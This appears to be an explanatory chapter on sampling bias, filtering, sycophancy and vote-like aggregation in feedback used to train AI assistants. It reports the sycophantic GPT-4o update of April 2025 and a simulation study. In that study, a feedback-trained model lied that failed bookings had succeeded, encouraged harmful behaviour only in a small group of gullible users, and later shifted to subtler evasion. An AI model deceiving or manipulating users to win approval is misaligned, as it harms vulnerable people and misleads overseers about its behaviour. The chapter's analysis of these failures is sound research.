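A survey of whoever is active this month will reach too many frequent users, an error called heavy-user bias. If dissatisfied people use the assistant less or quit, the survey will also reach too many satisfied users. The error from missing people who quit is called survivor bias.

Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, give a worked example. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to be active in the next period. In the simplest case, with 1,000 users, all 600 satisfied users return and 280 of the 400 dissatisfied ones do. A survey of the active users then finds that 68% are satisfied (600 of 880), even though everyone answered honestly and the assistant has not improved.

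If the number of active users stays steady, their formula for the error simplifies to

error = s(1 − s)Δ / (1 − (1 − s)Δ)

where s is the true share of satisfied users and Δ is the gap in the probability of returning. With s = 0.6 and Δ = 0.3, the error is 0.08, or eight percentage points.

The gap of 0.3 is an assumption, and Xiu and colleagues measured a much smaller one. They work at Apple and studied logs from consenting users of a smartphone voice assistant. Human reviewers judged the response to one request from each of about 14,000 users in August 2021 and rated about 80% of the responses helpful. The researchers then compared users who had received helpful responses with those who had received unhelpful ones, adjusting for differences such as device, type of request and earlier activity. An unhelpful response made users up to 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned. The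 gap peaked after about a day and was no longer statistically significant after about a week.

Putting 0.032 into the formula gives a measured satisfaction of 60.8% instead of 68%. This calculation probably understates the problem, because one bad response is not the same as being dissatisfied overall, and several bad responses may add up. Still, the eight-point error only illustrates what could happen and does not estimate the actual error. The Cider Chat data are also weak evidence of the problem. Programmers who wrote in a more negative tone during one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15.

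When people stop using an assistant, it also stops receiving their requests. Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users of the voice assistant for six months and measured how unusual their requests were. They used a score called perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the wording a lower probability. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about the barometric pressure in a named place scored 27.1. In their first month, new users' requests scored 30% higher on average than those of existing users, and the difference then shrank. The average was 10.6 for new users who soon stopped using the assistant and 7.5 for those who stayed.

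The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to unusual requests as to ordinary ones. Some people who wanted more from it apparently left, and others learned to ask for less. The later logs therefore show fairly satisfied people asking questions the assistant can answer. Current chatbots can handle far more requests than a voice assistant of 2021, so the effect may be smaller for them. But someone who stopped asking a chatbot for legal help after one bad experience would also be missing from its later feedback on legal answers.

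Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from everyone who has used the assistant, or as close to that as possible, rather than only those active in a given period. They also recommend keeping the exploratory requests that people make before they learn what works.

### Correcting for unequal reaction rates

Suppose a million people use an assistant. Of these, 70% prefer style A, such as short answers, and 30% prefer style B, such as long ones. The people who prefer B give feedback five times as often as those who prefer A, and everyone's feedback favours the style they prefer.

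| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 700,000 | 300,000 |
| Share who react | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Reactions | 700 | 1,500 |
| Share of the feedback | 32% | 68% |
| Reactions divided by reaction rate | 700,000 | 300,000 |

B gets 1,500 of the 2,200 reactions, or 68%, although most people prefer A. The error comes from which users react, not how many. If the company had picked 2,200 users at random and all of them had answered, the result would usually have been within two percentage points of the truth. Collecting ten times as many reactions in the same way would give 68% again and make the company more confident in the wrong result.

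The last row shows the corrected count. If one in 1,000 people who prefer A reacts, and one in 200 who prefer B, then each reaction for A stands for 1,000 people and each reaction for B stands for 200. Weighting the reactions this way restores the true split of 70 to 30. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each person's weight is one divided by the probability that they appear in the data. Xiu and colleagues used a version of it to compare users who had received helpful and unhelpful responses, and they note that it is very sensitive to extreme probabilities. If only one in 100,000 members of some group reacts, a single careless tap will count for 100,000 people.

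The correction also requires an accurate reaction rate for each group. If the company believes that 0.2% of those who prefer A react, when the true figure is 0.1%, it will estimate that 350,000 people prefer A and 300,000 prefer B, a near tie. If it knows only the overall rate of 0.22%, it will divide both counts by the same number and still find that 68% prefer B.

Companies can measure reaction rates for groups they can identify, such as people in one country or people using the phone app. Suppose B is popular mainly on phones, and phone users tap more often whichever answer they prefer, because the button is easier to reach. Correcting each group's count for its reaction rate then recovers the true split, because within each group, people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally likely to react.

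Suppose the assistant answers in style A by default, and the people who prefer B react more often because they are annoyed. If the share of people who prefer B is the same on phones and desktops, the reaction rate will be 0.22% on each, and weighting by device will change nothing. The company would need the reaction rate among people who prefer B. To calculate that, it would have to divide 1,500 by the number of people who prefer B, which is the number it was trying to find.

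The same 2,200 reactions would arise if 68% of users preferred B and everyone reacted equally often. Without any assumption about who reacts, we can conclude only that at least 1,500 people prefer B and at least 700 prefer A, so the true share for B could be anywhere from 0.15% to 99.93%.

A better approach is to ask people who have not volunteered. Zhu and colleagues mention sites that email customers to request reviews, which can bring in more representative ones. A company could likewise show a question to a random selection of users. Some would ignore it, but the possible error would be smaller. If 60% answered and 30% of those preferred B, the true share would be between 18% and 58%, whatever the rest preferred. That range is wide, but it rules out 68%.

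### What a company discards

Companies also clean the feedback they receive. Removing spam and duplicates is uncontroversial, but other decisions depend on what the company considers a good contribution. When Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, it said it aimed to learn from helpful feedback while avoiding unhelpful or dangerous responses. Someone has to decide which feedback is helpful, and a rule that excludes vandals may also exclude sincere people with unusual views.

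*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) uses BlenderBot 3 as an example of a system whose developers should document such decisions. It proposes that developers keep a public record and update it as the system changes. Among other things, the record would state whether the data could suffer from sampling bias and whether the developers reweight, filter or discard any of it. Outsiders could then see where users had been left out, though the record would not make the feedback more representative.

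Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what is lost by filtering feedback for agreement between raters, which is tempting because it seems to remove mistakes. Their paper, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, was presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and had another language model score the toxicity of the models' answers.

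| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring full agreement lost most of the benefit of training. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information and that companies should not treat it as noise. However, this filter also discarded about 85% of the rated answers, so it may have done poorly largely because little data was left. The result for averaging supports their view better, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping everything, even though it leaves only one number per answer, just as keeping one person's rating does.

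### Recruiting people instead

A company or research group can avoid many of these filters by choosing whom to ask and paying them to answer. Three public examples of such curated pools differ in useful ways. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It dates from late 2023, and newer models have long replaced the ones its participants judged, but its design remains instructive. Another is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, present in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

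| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 1,095 |
| Origin | Born in 75 countries, all English-speaking | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | US, Germany |
| Prompts | Participants' own, many on values or controversies | Some set, some participants' own | Set, all related to gender |
| Task | Rate up to four answers on a scale | Choose the best of four answers | Rate one answer on five qualities |
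| Amount | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons, 66% not in English | 27,375 ratings |
| People per prompt or answer | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | About three |

PRISM included people whom live feedback would miss, such as the about 16% of participants who had never knowingly used a language model. Kirk and colleagues also recruited samples in Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity, although some skew remained. The pool as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

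The researchers used it to simulate what happens when a few people choose for many. They drew small groups from the American sample, used each group's average ratings to select one of 21 models, and then checked how everyone in the sample had rated that model. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to select a model that the whole sample rated poorly. Groups of 100 men selected worse models for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100 did.

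The choices made by groups of 100 white people got a higher average rating across the whole sample than those made by representative groups of the same size, but they left non-white participants worse off. A company that judged its feedback by average satisfaction would see an improvement. Better sampling would still leave most people preferring something else, because even the most popular model was participants' first choice only 45% of the time when its answer was among those offered.

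### Does it matter who gives the feedback?

Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups of people. Men had rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants had rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. For each comparison, the researchers used the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white and Black participants' feedback differed by 0.046 on the same measure.

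These differences are statistically significant but modest. Using women's ratings instead of men's changed the toxicity score about a sixth as much as keeping every rating instead of requiring full agreement. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal, so a company could match the population's demographics exactly and still get an unrepresentative set of opinions.

The measurement also favours some groups over others. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time. If Black participants and GPT-4o-mini regard different answers as emotionally aware, a model trained on those participants' ratings might suit them better and still receive a lower score. The experiment shows that models behave differently when trained on different groups' feedback, but it can't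 show that any one group's feedback makes them better for everyone.

### The answers people never see

Even a perfectly representative group can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like comfort that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular reply. If the model writes four secular replies, a person who wanted a religious one will pick one of the four, and their choice won't show what they wanted.

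To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people, separate from the annotators in their dataset, in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers expressing different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same everyday prompts. In English, the models' answers covered the range of values preferred by only 41% of people. When models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

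Instructing a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this figure to 60%. The researchers also tested how this affected training. They had a language model pick the answers that best fitted a given set of values, then trained other models on those choices. Models trained on choices from ordinary sets of answers expressed the chosen values hardly more than before, while those trained on choices from the varied sets gave answers that fitted the values better than the original model's around 70% to 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of instruction to produce most of the opening answers in Community Alignment.

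This problem is probably worse for live feedback, because a user who sees only one answer can't choose a different one. The company can learn from a thumbs-down that something was wrong with the answer, but not that a religious reply would have been right. Reweighting the feedback can't recover that preference, because no user had a chance to express it.

### Using both kinds of pool

With a curated pool, researchers can know who was asked, hear from people who would never press a feedback button, and have several people judge the same answer. But curated pools have selection problems too. PRISM's participants had signed up for paid online tasks, and people who do that may differ from others in ways that age, sex and ethnicity do not capture.

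The designers of a curated pool also influence what people talk about. When Kirk and colleagues asked for conversations about values or controversies, participants raised subjects such as abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Without that instruction, they were more likely to ask about recipes and travel. The models' ranking changed too. Zephyr-7B did well on controversies but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Feedback from live users at least reflects how often they ask for different things, and it changes as their needs change.

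A company can use a representative panel to correct for differences in how often users react. In the example with styles A and B, a panel could establish that about 70% of users prefer A. The company could then infer that the 700 reactions for A came from a group of about 700,000 people, a rate of 0.1%, and calculate the rate for B in the same way. It could use these rates, which it could not learn from the reactions alone, to weight later feedback about style as long as people's habits of reacting stayed the same. A change to the button or to the assistant's default style might alter those habits, so the company would have to consult the panel again.

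## When users approve of what is bad for them

Even if every user reacted to every answer and the company weighted the reactions perfectly, it would know only which answers its users approve of, not whether those answers are good for them.

Suppose a woman tells the assistant that she is about to leave her job and put her savings into a café. The assistant replies that her plan is sound and her courage is inspiring, and she clicks thumbs-up. That click could mean four different things.

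The first is momentary approval, which means that the reply pleased her when she read it. The click directly shows only this. A considered preference is what she would want after thinking it over, with no new facts. By the next morning she may have decided that she asked because she had doubts, and that the praise didn't settle them. An informed preference is what she would want if she also knew the relevant facts, such as how much of the takings would go on rent, or that the assistant praises nearly every plan it reads. Her interest is what would make her life go better, whether or not she would choose it.

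Informed preference and interest are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose she learns all the facts and still wants the café because she would hate never to have tried. Some philosophers hold that a person's good consists in getting what they would want if informed, and on that view the café is good for her. Others think financial security is good for a person whatever they prefer, so they may disagree.

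Also, her click rates the reply, not the café. She can want to open a café and still want to hear what might go wrong, so an assistant can list the risks without assuming that she is making a mistake.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward used in training. The update made the assistant so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

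OpenAI had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each, it tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

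The combined model did well on automated tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone than about flattery. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-launch checks measured it. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

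The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded, partly from users' feedback, that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

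OpenAI's two public explanations differ somewhat on the cause. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May says that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it.

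The company is more definite that it released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. It had therefore used their approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked. Counting thumbs-ups in a trial is a poor way to detect that a model has learned to get them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unhealthy personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when live trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier statement, OpenAI had also made more ambitious promises: to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, to let users choose among several personalities, and to explore democratic input into the default one.

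### A model that flattered 2% of its users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of this failure in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that is now obsolete. Their results don't describe today's models, but the way the failure arose doesn't depend on the model's age.

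In each round, the model replied to thousands of prompts, a second language model played the user and rated the replies, and the researchers trained the first model on those ratings. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the failure. Honest reports of the failure got poor ratings, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, simulated users described a temptation such as drug use and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. The assistant was cautious at first, but within a few rounds it encouraged them.

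Few real users would reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. They divided the users in the therapy-style setting into "gameable" people, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and independent people, who rated harmful encouragement badly. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

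Such a small group was enough because the model could tell its members apart from other users. Out of 100 users, a model that encourages everyone pleases two, one that cautions everyone pleases 98, and one that encourages only those two and cautions the rest pleases all 100. The other 98 never see the harmful replies, so their ratings don't penalize them. Williams and colleagues point out that training on annotators' feedback carries less of this risk, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

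They tried two remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety data as up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it taught the assistant to stop lying about bookings and use a subtler tactic, talking users out of making them.

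The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful answers. They also say that one of their settings, in which users had a good experience after taking a harmful action, is unrealistic. The experiment does show that an assistant can have a low average rate of harm and still reliably harm a few people.

### What real users rated highly

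Two years later, data from real users filled part of that gap. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude (*Who's in Charge*, 2026). They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Some users asked what to text a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

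In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got more thumbs-ups than average. But approval fell below average where the text showed that users had acted on the assistant's moral judgment or script. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

This fits the idea that people approve of such help until they see its consequences, but doesn't prove it, because risky conversations are concentrated in subjects such as relationships, where people may give more thumbs-ups whatever the assistant does. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a real and lasting wish to defer to someone else.

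### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the effect of the subject. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared eleven language models with people and found that the models endorsed the behaviour of someone asking for advice 49% more often. When Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

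The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, but did not know about that verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get replies that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it.

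After the real-life discussions, people who had received endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

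The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live chats, the researchers also had only one side of each story, and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misled people, because those disputes had an outside verdict.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Over three weeks, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt more understood by the chatbot, increasingly so over time. But they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus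 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Two other experiments found less harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one told to be more sycophantic, and some to none.

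The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's initial leanings than against them. Even so, talking to it moved people away from those leanings on average, and it improved their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. A more sycophantic chatbot was less beneficial, but it did not make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

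Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its comments on their emails. When simulated users pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%. The human participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions above the one without special instructions.

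Which version people used also made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their finished emails. But with around 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed modest effects. Opinions about the four-day week are also poorly suited to detecting harm, because nobody can check whether changing one was a mistake.

The ratings in these experiments suggest that people like about as much agreement as current assistants already give them, and dislike getting noticeably less. If so, training an assistant on approval would hinder attempts to make it franker, but would not make it increasingly flattering. However, the GPT-4o trial is some evidence that users can approve of more flattery than usual, at least at first.

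The harm seems to depend on what the flattering answer leaves out. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot favoured people's leanings but still told them things they had overlooked. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which was what participants most needed to hear. The woman with the café plan may lose little from being called brave if the reply also mentions the rent.

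### The argument for overriding approval

The case for training an assistant against its users' approval, for their own good, has four premises.

1. Training on approval makes an assistant give more of the answers that users approve of.
2. Users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.
3. In some of these cases the company can recognise the bad answer more reliably than users do when they rate it.
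4. A company that can recognise such answers, and can avoid them at little cost to users, ought to avoid them.

If all four premises are true, the company should sometimes reward answers that users like less. The first is hard to dispute after Meta's experience with hearts, where training produced many affectionate goodbyes. The evidence for the second is good for advice about personal conflicts but weaker for decisions in general.

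The third premise is true of some mistakes but doubtful for others. With the failed booking, the company has a log that the user can't see. She gave a thumbs-up because she thought she had a ticket, so ignoring that rating serves her wishes. With the café, the company may know how often new cafés close, but it doesn't know how much she hates her job. If she understands the odds and still wants to go ahead, the company has no log that would show she is wrong.

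People who object to paternalism (interfering with someone's choices for their own good) dispute the fourth premise. They argue that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. They also argue that a company is an odd guardian, since it has never met the user and has commercial reasons for wanting some kinds of behaviour. Sharma and colleagues worry about users giving up their judgment, but they also warn that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's risks disempowering the user, even when this is well intentioned.

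Appealing to users' welfare also doesn't ensure that a reply is good for them. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user.

Validation does have some value. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' own accounts of ChatGPT, found people who used it as an accessible form of therapy and described real benefits. Others lost their motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. These users' approval had depended on a false belief about the assistant, so it was not an informed preference.

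Philosophers often distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only when someone is choosing in ignorance or under pressure, from hard paternalism, which overrides even informed choices. Correcting a false claim about a booking is at most soft paternalism, and so is telling the woman about the rent, which leaves her as free to open the café as before. Her right to take the risk doesn't imply a right to be told there isn't one. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to help with her business plan, or that leaves out the good news to steer her away.

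### Asking users in a better way

A company might avoid paternalism altogether by finding a better measure of what users themselves want, for example by asking them later. A month after the conversation, the woman could say whether the advice had helped her, and her answer would be closer to a considered preference than her first click was. But in hindsight people can confuse the quality of advice with luck. The café might fail because of roadworks that nobody could have foreseen.

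The advice may also have changed the person who is now judging it. If an assistant talked someone out of apologising to a friend, she may be content a year later because she has come to think badly of the friend. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI affects what people want, argues that this is a general weakness of satisfying expressed preferences, because the approach cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from those that gain compliance by shaping what people come to want.

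OpenAI has promised to weight long-term satisfaction, but if it measures satisfaction by whether people come back, this correction may reward flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to return. Longer surveys might not help either. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot highly. The possible harm appeared in their satisfaction with friends and family, which a company would find only if it asked about users' lives outside the chatbot.

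Another option is to let users set how much the assistant agrees with them. This respects autonomy better than any hidden adjustment, but people may choose what flatters them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

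These people were choosing a conversation they had just enjoyed. Someone who opens a settings page and reads "agree with me even when I am wrong" is thinking more carefully about the choice, and may decide differently. A clearly labelled setting would be better evidence of what people want than repeated thumbs-ups. It would still do little to help the gullible or dependent users in the simulation, who are perhaps the most likely to choose more flattery.

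### Whether preferences are the right target

All these remedies have the assistant follow a better kind of preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant should not aim at preferences at all, because people build their preferences out of deeper values and reasons. The woman may want the café because she thinks it will pay, or because she values independence. Her click looks the same either way, but news about the rent would give her a reason to change her mind only if she wants the café for the money.

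They accept informed preferences as a partial solution. If people's wishes change only because they learn more, an assistant can aim at what they would want once they had learned it. But some changes have nothing to do with learning. After two years of running the café, the woman may care less about independence and more about security. Her later self is no better informed about what to value than her earlier self was, so following her informed preferences doesn't settle which of the two the assistant should serve.

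A second difficulty is that people sometimes adjust their wishes to what is available to them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made this problem of adaptive preferences prominent. A man who has given up on making friends may sincerely prefer an assistant's company, and more information might not change that. If bad circumstances produced the preference, satisfying it could help keep him in them.

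Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants. It puts a person's lasting values ahead of their immediate request, leaves room for those values to change without manipulating them, and respects other people. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without trying to optimise their life. The paper argues that annotators already work somewhat in this way, because they judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful rather than whether they personally want it.

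A defender of preferences can reply that someone has to decide what a good assistant is. If the standard comes from what people would agree to after reflection, it still depends on their preferences about how assistants should behave. If it comes from anywhere else, the company may just be imposing its own taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the first of these objections by treating preferences as evidence about the right standard instead of as the standard itself, and they want the people affected to negotiate that standard. A defender can also point out that outsiders can easily call a preference adaptive when they merely disapprove of it.

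The two sides would give an assistant nearly the same instructions for the woman with the café plan: tell her the risks, then help her with whatever she decides. They disagree about the man who has given up on friends. Someone who aims at informed preferences would have the assistant make sure he knows what else is open to him and then take him at his word. On the good-assistant view, the assistant would also keep him company, but it would keep treating his resignation as something that might change, and would avoid becoming a reason for it to last. That second policy is probably better for him if his preference is adaptive, but it is condescending if it isn't, and his thumbs-ups wouldn't show which is true.

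## Pooled feedback as a vote

Even if everyone who gives feedback knows what is good for them and reports it honestly, they will still want different things. A company that trains one assistant on all their feedback has to turn many preferences into one ranking of answers. Any procedure for doing this is an aggregation rule. Pooling everyone's feedback applies such a rule, as an election does openly, even if nobody at the company chose it.

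### The rule inside the reward model

The Borda score of an answer is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent way of counting votes in the 18th century. Under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda scores.

The result depends on several conditions, most of which real training breaks. It covers one prompt at a time and assumes enough data to know, for any two answers, what share of people prefers each. The company must draw the two answers in each comparison independently from the same pool. The reward model must be able to give any answer any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. The best-fitting scores must also be finite. They are not if one answer wins every comparison, but a small penalty on large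 scores fixes this.

The proof is short. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, and r for the score. Fitting finds the scores that minimise the average, over pairs, of

−P(y, z) · log sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, nudging one answer's score up or down no longer helps, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. For every answer y, this gives

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

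The left side is the win rate the formula predicts for y against a random alternative, and the right side is y's Borda score, which is its actual win rate. Fitting makes the two equal for every answer. Against the same alternatives, an answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

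### Three colours for a hallway

Suppose five neighbours ask an assistant what colour to paint their shared hallway, and they judge three answers: red, green and blue. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Each neighbour compares all three pairs of answers.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against red | | 3 | 0 |
| Wins against blue | 2 | | 2 |
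| Wins against green | 5 | 3 | |
| Total wins | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Red comes first, although three of the five neighbours prefer blue to everything else. Blue is the majority winner, meaning it beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. Such an answer is also called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these 15 judgments gives red a score about 0.3 above blue's, and blue a score about 1.2 above green's. The formula then predicts that red will beat blue 58% of the time, but red actually wins 40% of the time. It also predicts too few wins for red over green (82% instead of 100%) and too many for blue over green (78% instead of 60%). These errors cancel out in each answer's overall win rate, because the fit guarantees only that the overall rates match the data.

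If the starting assistant suggested the three colours equally often and the penalty for drift was weak (β = 0.2), the trained assistant would suggest red about 82% of the time. But the Borda order only determines how much more likely each answer becomes. An assistant that rarely suggested red at the start might still suggest it less often than blue after training.

There is a good case for red, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Choosing blue leaves those two neighbours each two places below their favourite, a total of four places, while choosing red leaves the other three each one place below theirs, a total of three. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the Borda rule favours breadth of acceptability, which often means a compromise that no group strongly objects to. Critics reply that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some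 people love and others hate.

The first argument for blue is majority rule, since choosing red lets two people overrule three. Red also leads only because the assistant suggested green, which everyone considers worse than red. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. Counting places is a reasonable way to measure strength of feeling only if the answers in between are evenly spaced. The comparisons don't show whether the two neighbours who put green between red and blue hardly care about the colour, or whether the other three detest red.

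### How practice changes the rule

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects have several annotators judge the same pair of answers and keep only the majority's verdict. In the hallway example, the labels would then show blue beating red, blue beating green and red beating green, but not how close each vote was. Training on such labels ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Blue wins two, red one and green none, so discarding the minority verdicts changes the winner to blue.

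This is less likely to happen with feedback from live users, because each user reacts to an answer in their own conversation and the same answer rarely gets a second judgment. Pooled comparisons from users should therefore stay closer to the Borda rule.

The Copeland rule selects the majority winner whenever there is one, but sometimes there isn't. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so all three answers tie under the Copeland rule.

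With enough data, Meta's heart model would rank answers by the share of users who tap the heart. This resembles approval voting, in which people mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. It differs in that someone who rarely taps has little influence on the ranking, a kind of unequal weight that the next section discusses.

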